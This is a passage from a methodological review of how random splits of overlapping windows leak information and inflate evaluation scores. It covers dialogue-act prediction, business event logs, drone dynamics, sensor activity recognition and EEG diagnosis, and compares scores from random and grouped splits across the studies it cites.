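In another control, they shuffled the labels of the leaked rows within each conversation and left the text unchanged. The gain disappeared in SGD and AMI, so it depended on the neighbour's label, not only its words. About a quarter of the gain remained in STAR, where the assistant's turns follow templates and a shuffled label is often still correct.

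Amini and colleagues expected the row after the test turn to help on transitions, but it did not. Copying the next act is right for only 7 to 20 per cent of transitions.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the ten most similar training windows, gained 0.2009 on continuations in SGD, about seven times as much as the logistic regression. RoBERTa, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on each collection, showed no detectable effect of the adjacent row. The evidence for this is stronger in AMI, where the uncertainty interval ends at 0.042, far below the logistic regression's 0.221, than in STAR, where it reaches 0.120, almost as high as the logistic regression's 0.129. In SGD, RoBERTa was already close to a perfect score, which left little room for a gain. Leakage did affect RoBERTa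 in AMI, where it improved slightly when any rows from the same meeting were in training.

### When the random split gives the lower score

Amini and colleagues also ran the comparison an ordinary analyst would make, scoring the logistic regression under a plain random split of windows and under a grouped split. The numbers are the random-split score minus the grouped-split score.

| Collection | All turns | Continuations | Transitions |
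|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.0094 | +0.0175 | −0.0148 |
| STAR | −0.0312 | +0.1406 | −0.0513 |
| AMI | +0.0411 | +0.2256 | −0.0147 |

In SGD and STAR, the leaking split gave the worse overall score. In SGD, the nearest-neighbour classifier's score fell by 0.0903, so a strong leak can be mistaken for a weak model. Comparing the two splits and finding no inflation therefore does not show that the random split is safe. Likewise, if a new system scores below a published one, that does not show that its split was cleaner.

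The remedy is to report scores for continuations and transitions separately, as well as the total. A high score on continuations and a low one on transitions does not prove a leak, because a model trained without one can show the same pattern in conversations where acts tend to repeat. A better check takes the scores from an existing random split and compares test turns whose neighbour landed in training with those whose neighbour did not, first among continuations and then among transitions. Among continuations this gave differences of 0.032 in SGD, 0.090 in STAR and 0.225 in AMI, compared with 0.029, 0.129 and 0.221 in the randomised experiment. The check is less reliable than the experiment because it compares different turns, but it requires no retraining.

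### Examples retrieved from the same conversation

A neighbouring window's label can leak to a language model through the prompt, even if the model was never trained on that window. Developers often put a few solved examples into the prompt, choosing the ones most similar to the test case. If the pool of examples includes windows from the test conversation, the search is likely to return the one next to the test case.

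Amini and colleagues tested this on SGD and AMI with two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model received four examples, chosen from a pool by similarity of wording. The leaking pool contained earlier labelled turns of the test conversation, and the other pool contained only other conversations. They drew two samples of 750 turns from each collection, and the table combines both samples. The first two columns of results show the geometric average of the factor by which the leaking pool changed the probability of the correct act.

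| Collection and model | Continuations | Transitions | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, Qwen | × 1.6 | × 0.53 | −1.1 |
| SGD, Mistral | × 1.7 | × 0.47 | −3.8 |
| AMI, Qwen | × 13 | × 0.58 | +3.6 |
| AMI, Mistral | × 11 | × 0.42 | +2.0 |

The leak raised the probability of the correct act on continuations and lowered it on transitions in every row. Accuracy moved by less than four points, and for Qwen on SGD the change was within the margin of error. The effects were less clear in the separate samples than in the combined ones, and four of the sixteen effects on continuations or transitions had intervals that included zero. The copying is easy to see on AMI, where, in the first sample, Qwen wrongly predicted the previous act for 10 per cent of turns where the act changed with the clean pool and 34 per cent with the leaking one. On SGD this rate changed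 by at most five points.

The effects on AMI may be unusually large because the models were poor at the task. With examples in the prompt, their accuracy was between 9 and 16 per cent, while always repeating the previous act would score 23 per cent. A model that performs poorly may be more likely to copy a label from its prompt, so stronger models may copy less.

The leak also depends on the search method. Searching by wording returned the adjacent window for 98 per cent of turns in SGD, 99 per cent in AMI and 76 per cent in STAR. A neural search that compares meanings returned it for 43, 84 and 27 per cent. Amini and colleagues did not run the language models with examples from the neural search.

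Leaving the test conversation out of the example pool did not detectably reduce accuracy on SGD. In the first sample, Qwen reached 51.6 per cent with similar examples from other conversations and 48.9 per cent with the leaking pool, which included the test conversation. It reached 34.6 per cent with random examples and 26.1 per cent with none, so similar examples helped even when they came from other conversations.

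### How common the leaking split is

Amini and colleagues reviewed 78 studies from 2019 to 2026 that trained models on windows of dialogue. Two of them independently read each study and any public code. Four studies split the data by window, 46 kept conversations whole or used an official grouped split, and six used different splits for different parts of the work. In the remaining 22, many of them on counselling or medicine, the unit of splitting was unclear. The sample is incomplete, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

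A split by window does not prove that a published score is wrong. In *Dialogue-Act Prediction of Future Responses based on Conversation History*, Tanaka, Takayama and Arase (2019) cut 1,155 telephone conversations into 212,367 windows of five utterances and divided the windows at random, with 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for development and testing. Their model predicted the next act correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for a table of which act most often follows which. More than half the acts in these conversations are statements, and a statement tends to be followed by another, so copying a neighbouring window's label would often be right. But the model also received the true acts of the earlier turns as input in both training and testing, so that label may have added little. Nobody has measured how much the split mattered, since the code and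 the split are not public.

### New conversations or later turns

Here too, whether a neighbouring move's label counts as leakage depends on the prediction target. If the target is new conversations, no label from a test conversation may enter the training data or the pool of examples.

To predict later turns in a conversation already under way, a model may use any earlier acts that the system would have at that moment. A booking assistant has access to its own previous acts because it produced them. In a meeting, somebody would have to label each remark as it was made; otherwise the model can use only its own predictions of earlier acts. Where the acts are known, repeating the previous one is a fair baseline, and a model is useful only if it beats that baseline.

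A random split of windows suits neither target, because it also puts later windows from the same conversation into training. If windows advance one utterance at a time, the test turn appears in the next five windows. With 80 per cent of windows in training, the chance that at least one of those five is among them is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. In the set-up of Tanaka and colleagues, those windows include the act of the test turn as an input. For a conversation in progress, a split has to cut each conversation at one point and train only on what comes before it.

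Which model looks best can also depend on whether the models are given the current emotion. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) compared six neural networks that predict whether the emotion in the next turn will differ from the current one. The baseline was a table of how often one emotion follows another. A deployed system has to estimate the current emotion, and a comparison is unfair if only one side is given the true one. When the table used estimates, all six networks beat it on all four collections of conversations, though outside DailyDialog only one of these advantages was statistically reliable. When the table and the networks both received the true current emotion, the networks still led on DailyDialog, by 0.106 to 0.132 in AUROC, but the table led on MELD by 0.032 to 0.064, and the two were about equal on IEMOCAP.

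Wen and colleagues also found two leaks that splitting by conversation does not prevent. In DailyDialog, 134 of the 1,000 test conversations were exact copies of training conversations under different numbers. They removed the copies before choosing any settings, as the developers of the Melee model did with duplicate replays. The second leak comes from networks that read a conversation in both directions, as many emotion recognition networks do, so that their summary of turn 5 already contains information from turn 6. This is harmless when the conversation is finished, but in forecasting it gives the network information about the answer. Wen and colleagues tested for this leak by replacing all later turns with random noise. The outputs for earlier turns did not change, which showed that their networks used no information from later turns.

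### Business processes: the same sequence in different cases

Companies record their work in event logs, where each case, such as a loan application or help desk request, is a sequence of activities. A model can learn to predict the next activity from the earlier ones. This resembles predicting the next dialogue act, with the case as the episode and the activity as the event. With event logs, though, researchers have usually kept each case whole on one side of the split, but most test sequences still have a copy in the training data.

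In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) measured how many test sequences in five public logs were duplicates, meaning that some training case began with the same activities in the same order. More than 80 per cent were duplicates in every log, whether they split the cases at random or by time, because most cases follow a few standard routes. Holding out entire routes does not solve this either, as Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process*, because different routes often begin the same way.

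A duplicate sequence does not always reveal the next activity. Suppose a sequence continues with activity D in 450 cases and with activity E in 500. A model that has learned these counts exactly should always predict E, and it will be right 52.6 per cent of the time. Pfeiffer and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each log. In the help-desk log, nearly all test sequences were duplicates, yet the best possible accuracy from the order of activities alone was below 80 per cent. In the conversations, by contrast, the neighbour's label is either right or wrong for each turn.

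Pfeiffer and colleagues regard the duplicates as leakage because the score does not measure how a model handles sequences it has never seen. The concern is reasonable, but the duplicates come from different cases, and next month's cases will also follow the standard routes. A test set full of familiar sequences is therefore representative if the target is all future cases, and removing them would make the score too pessimistic. But if the target is unusual cases, which may be the ones a manager most wants warnings about, the duplicates hide how well the model predicts them. Abb and colleagues themselves ask whether models need to generalise at all when old and new behaviour are so alike.

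Reporting both scores removes the need to choose. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained two networks on the earlier half of the cases in each of two loan-application logs and tested them on the later half. One network, an LSTM, used only the order of activities, while the other, MPPN, could also use details such as who carried out each step. About 78 per cent of test sequences in each log were duplicates, even with half the cases held out.

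| Log and network | Accuracy on all test sequences | Accuracy on unseen sequences only |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 log, LSTM | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| 2012 log, MPPN | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| 2017 log, LSTM | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| 2017 log, MPPN | 91.2% | 82.7% |

Removing the duplicates widened the gap between the two networks from about one point to nine on the 2012 log, but narrowed it from four points to under two on the 2017 log. The duplicates include the short, common beginnings whose next move is easiest to predict. Some of the fall in accuracy is therefore probably due to the remaining cases being harder, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation.

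Splitting by time requires a rule for cases still running when the training period ends. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) describes a split with a cutoff after 80 per cent of the time that the log covers. Cases completed before the cutoff go into the training set, and those still running at that point go into the test set. The model can then use the early steps of a running case as input, as it would in practice, without having trained on that case.

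Because so many sequences repeat, simple counting is a strong baseline. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, Weytjens and Weber (2026) compared it with language models of up to four billion parameters, fine-tuned on seven logs with a split designed to prevent leakage over time. The counting baseline looked only at the last activity and predicted whatever had most often followed it in training. The language models were more accurate on only two logs, the 2012 and 2017 loan applications. Counting took one or two seconds, while fine-tuning the largest family of models took between four minutes and almost five hours. None of the earlier studies of next-activity prediction that Weytjens and Weber cite included such a baseline, so high accuracy in those studies may be due more to the regularity of the process than to the model.

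## Drone flights and video scenes: windows cut from one recording

In the dialogue collections, neighbouring windows had four of their five utterances in common. Windows cut from a sensor recording can share almost everything. A motion sensor may produce 50 or 100 samples a second, and a model usually needs several seconds of them at once. Analysts therefore slide a window of L samples along the recording and move it forward by s samples each time. Two neighbouring windows then share

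(L − s) / L

of their samples. A window of ten samples that moves five at a time shares half its content with the next one.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, used much larger overlaps. They wanted to locate people in mines, where satellite signals don't reach. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place, so they trained networks to recognise a stretch of gallery from a phone's magnetic readings. Their longest windows had 700 samples, or 14 seconds. With a step of one sample, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 samples, or 99.86 per cent.

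They trained 112 versions of the network under three splits and measured precision (the share of the network's answers that are correct), averaged over all places. The median was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had contributed no training data, and 0.532 when both the person and the phone were new.

A longer step between windows reduces their overlap. Among otherwise similar networks, increasing the step from 2 to 20 lowered the median random-split score by 0.042, and increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Some of this drop is unrelated to leakage, because a step of 100 gives only a fiftieth as many training windows as a step of 2, but the experiment does not show how much. A longer step also does not make a random split safe. With 700-sample windows, consecutive windows still overlap by 86 per cent at a step of 100.

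The random split was also useless for choosing between networks. Platte and colleagues set aside 16 versions that used only the strength of the magnetic field and failed under every split. Among the other 96, the ranking under the random split had a correlation of −0.05 with the ranking on a new phone and −0.11 with the ranking on a new person. The new-phone and new-person rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. For example, in one mine, adding the phone's tilt and heading to the magnetic readings raised the median score by 0.010 under the random split but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone and by 0.174 on a new person. Platte and colleagues now report the overlap next to every random-split score and treat the score only as an upper bound.

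### Activity recognition, an early warning

Researchers who identify people's activities from motion sensors had noticed this problem by 2015. That year, in *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz proposed joining adjacent windows into longer stretches and assigning whole stretches to folds, which is a segment split. Scores fell significantly on both of their data sets, particularly for long, repetitive activities. *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) illustrates the method with stretches of 20 windows. Only the windows near the ends of a stretch then have close neighbours in another fold.

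Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, separated the effect of overlapping windows from the effect of having the same person in both training and test data. They used recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. For the two most accurate types of model, random folds overstated the score by about 10 per cent when windows did not overlap and by about 16 per cent when they did. Overlap therefore accounted for roughly six of the 16 points, and the rest came from other resemblances between one person's windows. Overlapping gave about nine times as much data but did not improve scores when the test people were absent from training. Random folds with overlapping windows also made longer windows look better for these two models, although shorter ones were better on new people.

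Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, listed 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that still combined sliding windows with random splits. They scored the same models both ways on three data sets. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, and 100 is perfect.

| Data | Overlap of neighbouring windows | Held-out groups | Random split | Grouped split |
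|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and door sensors in a home | 97% | Days | 95.2 | 56.6 |
| Body sensors, 9 people | 80% | People | 92.0 | 85.7 |
| Body sensors, 10 people | 50% | People | 98.0 | 85.8 |

The body-sensor data with less overlap showed the larger drop, so overlap alone cannot explain the differences. A random split also lets a model learn how each person moves, just as windows of a brain recording can identify a patient. Each body-sensor test held out only two people, so the size of the drop depends heavily on who they were.

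A drop in accuracy under a stricter split can reflect harder test data as well as leakage. *Fretiq* (2026) describes a model that recognises which guitar string is sounding from short frames of audio. When its developers held out a whole recording session instead of shuffled frames, accuracy fell by 10.7 points to 86.5 per cent. The shuffled test frames included near-copies of training frames from the same sustained note, but the held-out session was also harder, with more open strings and more varied ways of striking them.

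Holding out whole recordings is not enough if the same people appear in several of them. *Participant-Independent Validation of Smartphone Video and Wearable Inertial Sensing* (2026) compared two splits for a model that predicts how coaches rate a runner's form. With recordings held out, the F1 score (from 0 to 1) was 0.640 from video alone and 0.734 after adding a motion sensor. With runners held out, it was 0.310 from video and 0.267 with the sensor. A developer who used only the first split would conclude that the sensor was worth buying, though it did not improve the score on new runners.

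More recent benchmarks avoid the problem by splitting the data before cutting windows. *STELLA* (2026) divides seven data sets by person, trial, recording or stretch of time. *HARENA* (2026) holds out people in at most ten groups, which takes 10,564 training runs instead of the 25,688 needed to leave out each person in turn.

Grouping by person has a drawback if the model will make later predictions for the same person. Dehghani and colleagues note that holding out people would understate the performance of a fitness watch that its owner trains with a few labelled workouts, since the watch will be used on that same owner.

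### How much evidence overlapping test windows contain

A grouped split keeps copies out of the training data, but the test windows still overlap each other. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how this affects comparisons between models. They simulated two classifiers that were both right 80 per cent of the time, so any significant difference between them was a false alarm. A test at the 5 per cent level that treated windows as independent gave false alarms 5.4 per cent of the time without overlap, 8.5 per cent with half-overlapping windows and 16.9 per cent with 75 per cent overlap. Allowing for correlation between nearby windows reduced the last figure to 7.2 per cent.

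That correction was not enough for testing which classifier works better on new people. In a simulation where people and recording sessions differed from each other, treating windows as independent gave false alarms 72.4 per cent of the time, and correcting for nearby windows only reduced the rate to 66.2 per cent. Computing one difference between the classifiers for each person and testing across people reduced it to 5.5 per cent.

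On two real data sets, Shi and colleagues found that overlapping test windows by 75 per cent produced nearly four times as many windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information, measured by how far the variance of the estimate fell. One data set came from 22 people who wore motion sensors in daily life, and two classifiers differed in accuracy on it by 0.07 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for that difference was −0.36 to 0.50 for those recordings and −4.55 to 4.69 for new people. The second interval is about ten times wider because only 22 people took part.

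### A controlled test with drone flights

The activity-recognition studies compared whole splitting schemes, which usually differ in several ways. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, David Shulman kept the test flights and the amount of training data fixed, and changed only whether the model had trained on parts of those flights.

The data are 106 usable recordings of a 27-gram, four-rotor drone, sampled 100 times a second. A neural network receives the drone's current position, speed and orientation, its target position, its battery voltage and its motor commands, and predicts the change by the next sample. To forecast one second of flight, it makes 100 predictions, each starting from the one before, so small errors accumulate. Each training window is a single step. Two steps a few hundredths of a second apart are almost identical, even though they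 don't overlap the way the mine windows do.

Shulman held out 26 whole recordings and chose 50 starting points in each, which gave 1,300 forecasts. He then trained two versions of the network.

- The clean version learned from 16,000 windows, all from other flights.
- The contaminated version learned from 12,000 of the same windows and 4,000 from the test flights, which replaced the rest.

Both versions used the same 2,000 validation windows, from eight flights that were not in the test, to decide when to stop training. Shulman repeated the training with 20 random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of its training data. Before any of these runs, he chose the error in position after one second as the main measure. He would conclude that contamination had made the network look better than it was only if it lowered this error by at least 10 per cent and the 95 per cent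 interval for the difference lay entirely below zero.

The average error fell from 0.299 m to 0.262 m, or 12.1 per cent, which met the first condition. But the interval for the difference, −0.0735 m to 0.0011 m, included zero, so the preregistered test was negative. The data are compatible with a leak that cuts the apparent error by about a quarter and with one that has no effect.

Shulman also measured the error at other times and for a second network that received the distance to the target instead of the drone's absolute position. He wanted to know whether the first network was merely recognising places in the room.

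| Network | Seconds ahead | Clean error (m) | Contaminated error (m) | Reduction | 95% interval for the difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 17.8% | −0.0310 to −0.0106 |
| Absolute position | 1 | 0.299 | 0.262 | 12.1% | −0.0735 to 0.0011 |
| Absolute position | 2 | 0.739 | 0.662 | 10.4% | −0.1385 to −0.0156 |
| Relative position | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.085 | 16.1% | −0.0286 to −0.0042 |
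| Relative position | 1 | 0.301 | 0.251 | 16.8% | −0.0910 to −0.0103 |
| Relative position | 2 | 0.739 | 0.622 | 15.9% | −0.1724 to −0.0624 |

Five of the six intervals lie below zero, and the error fell in every row. This makes a real effect likely, but it does not reverse the preregistered result, because an analyst who can pick the most favourable of six measures will too often find an effect when there is none. Contamination also helped the network that never received absolute positions, so the effect can't come only from recognising places in the room.

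### Why more training runs would not settle it

Each version of the experiment gave 26 × 20 = 520 differences, one for each combination of flight and seed. They are not 520 independent results. All 20 differences for one flight depend on how hard that flight is, and all 26 for one seed come from the same pair of trained networks. Shulman's crossed analysis therefore treats each difference as the sum of an overall effect, a flight effect, a seed effect and a remainder. The standard error of the overall effect is

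√(A/26 + B/20 + R/520),

where A is the variance between flights, B the variance between seeds and R the variance of the remainder. Flights caused 95.9 per cent of the total under the square root, seeds 1.1 per cent and the remainder 3.0 per cent. Hundreds of extra training runs would hardly narrow the interval, but extra flights would.

Contamination helped some flights far more than others. Twelve of the 26 followed a three-leafed path called a trefoil, and for these the contaminated network was on average 0.002 m worse. In one flight, which tested the drone's response to a mixture of sine waves, it was 0.376 m better. That flight accounts for about two fifths of the average gain. This is plausibly because the clean training data already contained other trefoil flights, so a few more windows added little, but contained nothing like the sine-wave flight. The clean score therefore describes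 new flights of mostly familiar manoeuvres, and could be too optimistic for a manoeuvre the drone has never flown.

The contamination was also heavy. Shulman kept the exact starting points out of the 4,000 added windows, but 3,620 of them, or 90.5 per cent, fell within a two-second stretch that the network later had to forecast. The median distance to the nearest starting point was 0.26 seconds. Because the network had trained on pieces of the paths it was tested on, the 12.1 per cent should not be read as the typical effect of a random split. Shulman tried only this level of contamination and one choice of test flights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether contaminating 1 or 5 per cent of the windows would matter.

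### The first run and its contaminated validation data

This careful design was a second attempt. Shulman had first run an exploratory experiment with ten seeds and found a large gap between the two versions. An independent review then found several faults:

- The two versions had not trained on comparable amounts of data from comparable flights, so one may simply have had more to learn from.
- The validation data could include windows from the test flights. Training could then stop at the moment that suited those flights best, even in the version that was supposed to be clean.
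- Forecasts that went far astray could drop out of the average, which flatters a model that fails completely on the hardest cases.
- Shulman had added seeds after seeing results.
- The network without absolute positions had also lost the target position, so it no longer knew where the drone was meant to go.

In the second experiment, Shulman counted any forecast that strayed more than two metres as a two-metre error, which affected the verdict. If Shulman had averaged only the forecasts that stayed within two metres, the error would have fallen from 0.295 m to 0.253 m, with an interval from −0.0728 to −0.0104, and the result would have met both conditions.

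*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) measured the effect of contaminated validation data on a model that finds wheat heads in photographs. When the developers chose validation images at random, many were near-copies of training images, and the model scored 80.0 on validation but 61.5 on a separate test set. With a split that kept related images together, it scored 70.0 on validation and 62.5 on the test set. The model was about equally good both times, so the main harm of the random split was that developers without a separate test set would have overestimated the model and reported a score of 80.

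### Later frames of a known scene

A segment split seems a reasonable compromise, since it separates most neighbouring windows and lets every recording contribute to training. *The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) tests it on an animated film with 23 scenes. The task is to separate the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them, and the film's software provides the correct answer for each frame. Scores are in decibels. Higher is better, and each additional decibel means about a fifth less squared error. Woo trained the same network three times under each of three splits.

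| Test frames | Score for surface colour (dB) |
|---|---|
| Random frames | 17.65 |
| Later frames of scenes in the training data | 17.28 |
| Whole scenes that were not in the training data | 16.16 |

The random split scored 1.49 decibels higher than the whole-scene split, and testing on later frames removed only 0.37 decibels of that gap. The remaining 1.12 decibels correspond to about 23 per cent less squared error than on new scenes. A scene's characters, materials and lighting stay the same throughout, so a network trained on the earlier frames has already seen most of what the later ones contain.

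In another comparison, three networks scored between 1.60 and 1.97 decibels higher with random frames than with whole scenes. Woo reports p-values below 0.01 for all three, but these don't fit a paired test on three training runs. For two of the networks, the reported test statistics of 5.18 and 2.81 would give p-values of about 0.035 and 0.11. All three gaps are in the same direction, but their size is uncertain because there were only about five test scenes. Woo also reports that longer training on random frames once reached about 29 decibels, compared with 16 on whole scenes, though this was not a controlled comparison.

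How much leakage remains after holding out whole segments depends on what stays constant through the recording. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of recordings that use light to measure blood flow in the brain, compared splitting by shuffled trials with splitting by consecutive blocks from the same person. With blocks, accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points in most tasks, but by 3.5 to 12.3 points in four others. In two of those four, the mix of answers differed sharply between recording sessions, so a model could do well by recognising the session. The developers warn that blocks do not remove this shortcut, because the sessions are still tied to the answers.

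Splitting business data by calendar date leaves a similar problem. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), 75 per cent of mortgages had rows on both sides of a split made after the first 80 per cent of the data. The advantage from having the same loans on both sides remained, at 0.043 and 0.064 in two comparisons, and leaving a gap between training and test data did not remove it.

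A segment split can also make a model look worse than it is for some uses. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which contains recordings of nerve cells in animals, first used the earlier part of each session for training and the end for testing. Scores dropped sharply from validation to test in nearly all sessions because the signals drift over time. For one task, it therefore mixed training and test trials throughout the session. This makes sense for a model meant to estimate missing trials in a known session, but a device that has to keep working as the signals drift needs the harder test on the end of the session.

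### When there is only one recording

Sometimes there is no second recording to hold out. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise how worn a machine bearing is, using vibration data from a single test that ran until failure. They compared several ways of splitting that run. Each window had 30 rows.

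| Split | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single rows at random, then windows | 21.7% |
| Overlapping windows at random, step of one row | 99.9% |
| 16 contiguous chunks, then windows inside each | 13.0% |
| 44 contiguous chunks, then windows inside each | 30.0% |

Randomly splitting the rows before cutting windows scrambles their order, so the windows no longer show a continuous stretch of vibration. Randomly splitting overlapping windows leaves near-copies of test windows in the training set. Their labels are especially easy for a model to copy because Shamim and colleagues defined the wear stages by position in the run. Neighbouring windows therefore nearly always have the same label, unlike neighbouring turns in a conversation.

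Contiguous chunks remove all shared rows, provided the analyst assigns the chunks before cutting the windows. Chunk size is a compromise. With 16 chunks, some stages were missing from the test or validation data, and accuracy ranged from 0 to 65 per cent across five seeds. With 44 chunks, every stage was present, but accuracy still ranged from 20 to 60 per cent. In the final experiment the network reached 26.9 per cent, about half the score it would have got by always naming the first stage, which covers 55 per cent of the run. The network had therefore learned nothing useful, even though its accuracy under the random split was nearly perfect.

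This is the best argument for chunks, since they can reveal memorisation even when there is only one recording. But Shamim and colleagues concede that chunks cannot create additional independent runs. Even a good score on chunks would apply only to other stretches of the same bearing's life and would be no evidence about a second bearing. If a long recording has natural breaks, such as the days in the smart-home data, it is better to cut there, because less carries over across them.

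Chunks are a poor choice when whole episodes are available. Shamim and colleagues used the same procedure on simulated data from 100 aircraft engines and got an accuracy of 84.1 per cent. The data have 20,631 rows, or about 206 per engine, and the chunks have about 150 rows, so most engines are spread over more than one chunk. The training and test sets share no rows, but the network was still tested on some engines it had seen in training. Holding out whole engines would have tested it on new ones.

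## Brain recordings: recognising the person instead of the illness

Unlike the wear on a bearing, which changes during a run, a diagnosis normally stays the same throughout a recording. Every window cut from the recording of a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has the label "ADHD". A model trained on some of those windows can label the others correctly by recognising the child. Researchers call this identity confounding, because the score mixes the model's ability to recognise an illness with its ability to recognise people.

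People are easy to recognise from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal depends on the thickness of the skull, the contact between electrode and skin, and rhythms that differ from person to person and stay fairly stable over time. Clinical data sets often contain only a few dozen people, but a few minutes of recording from each person gives thousands of windows.

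### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain the problem with an invented example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and a model has to diagnose the disease from speed alone.

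If we hold out whole people for the test, the model can at best learn that slow walkers tend to be ill. This is right for the fast healthy person and the slow patient but wrong for the other two, so accuracy is about 50 per cent. If we hold out single records, nine others from the same person stay in the training data. The model then learns that a speed of 0.4 means healthy, because only one person walks at that speed and that person is healthy, and it scores 100 per cent.

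Now suppose someone reassigns the four diagnoses at random, giving all ten records from one person the same new label. Speed no longer has anything to do with illness, but the model still scores 100 per cent when the test holds out single records. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) use this idea as a test in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*. They shuffle the diagnoses between people, retrain the model, score it under the same split and repeat this many times. The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, so if the AUROC is typically above 0.5, the model is recognising people. The real score is evidence that the model recognises the disease only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. If the split holds out whole people, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5.

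The test needs a lot of computing and a reasonable number of people. With two patients and two healthy people, there are only six ways to assign the diagnoses, so even a perfect model could not be reliably distinguished from chance.

### The same models on known and new people

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) compares the two kinds of split on two public data sets. One has recordings of 121 children, 61 of them with ADHD, as they counted cartoon characters. The other has recordings of 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease, as they rested with their eyes open. Aggul reduced both to the same 18 electrodes and sampling rate, and cut them into two-second windows that overlapped by half. Aggul then described each window with 252 numbers, mostly the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each electrode, and trained a random forest of 300 trees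 to predict the diagnosis from them.

The random split put 80 per cent of the windows in the training data, and Aggul repeated it ten times. The grouped split divided the people into eight folds with similar shares of patients. The main score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on patients and on healthy people. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Data and score | Random windows | Whole people held out |
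|---|---|---|
| ADHD, balanced accuracy | 95.59% ± 0.44 | 60.98% ± 15.07 |
| ADHD, AUROC | 0.996 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's disease, balanced accuracy | 92.02% ± 0.53 | 56.17% ± 4.33 |
| Parkinson's disease, AUROC | 0.994 | 0.675 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten repeats or the eight folds. Balanced accuracy fell by about 35 points in both data sets, although they differ in age group, illness, task and equipment. Ordinary accuracy makes the Parkinson's model look better than it is, because the model scored 68.0 per cent on new people, while calling everyone ill would score about 67 per cent.

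Aggul had rescaled each electrode's signal by that person's own mean and spread, which removes differences in overall signal strength between people. The forest could evidently still tell people apart, probably by the balance between their slow and fast rhythms. An analyst therefore can't rely on rescaling to make a random split safe.

### Which models are most exposed

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) compared six kinds of model on the same 121 children, using ten folds for both splits. The four-second windows did not overlap, so shared samples cannot explain the results. Three models received the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at 19 electrodes, and the other three, all neural networks, received the signal itself.

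| Model | Accuracy, random windows | Accuracy, whole children held out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 65.3% | 61.6% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 72.5% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% |

A support vector machine classifies a case by comparing it with selected training cases, and a convolutional network slides short filters along the signal. A developer using the random split would have chosen the support vector machine, but the convolutional network scored higher on the grouped split, losing only 2.5 points. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman suggest that the strength of each band reflects fixed traits such as skull thickness, whereas filters on the raw signal respond more to its changes over time.

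Other results suggest that convolutional networks do not always resist identity confounding. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained one on two-second windows of raw EEG to separate 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent when they split the windows at random and 53.0 per cent when they held out whole people. The interval for the lower figure, 43.1 to 64.8, includes chance. Their network went through the training data 70 times, whereas Geethapriya and Pattabiraman stopped training when the error on a separate group of children stopped falling, which may have kept their network from memorising individuals.

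Their network's lead on new children is also uncertain. It recognised 88 per cent of the windows from children with ADHD but only 53 per cent of those from healthy children, and its AUROC of 0.72 matched the support vector machine's. In Aggul's study, a similar network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.5 per cent on the same children with two-second windows and 61.4 per cent with four-second windows.

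Identity confounding also occurs in recordings of movement. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, used 623 side-hop trials from 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery, half of whom feared another injury. They trained ten kinds of model to predict this fear from joint movement. Each person did five to ten trials, all with the same label. With trials split at random, extra trees, a relative of the random forest, reached an accuracy of 0.91. Testing on one left-out person at a time reduced it to 0.66. Logistic regression fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. Testing on people already seen in training raised the accuracy of flexible models most, as it did in Karim and Hossain's simulation.

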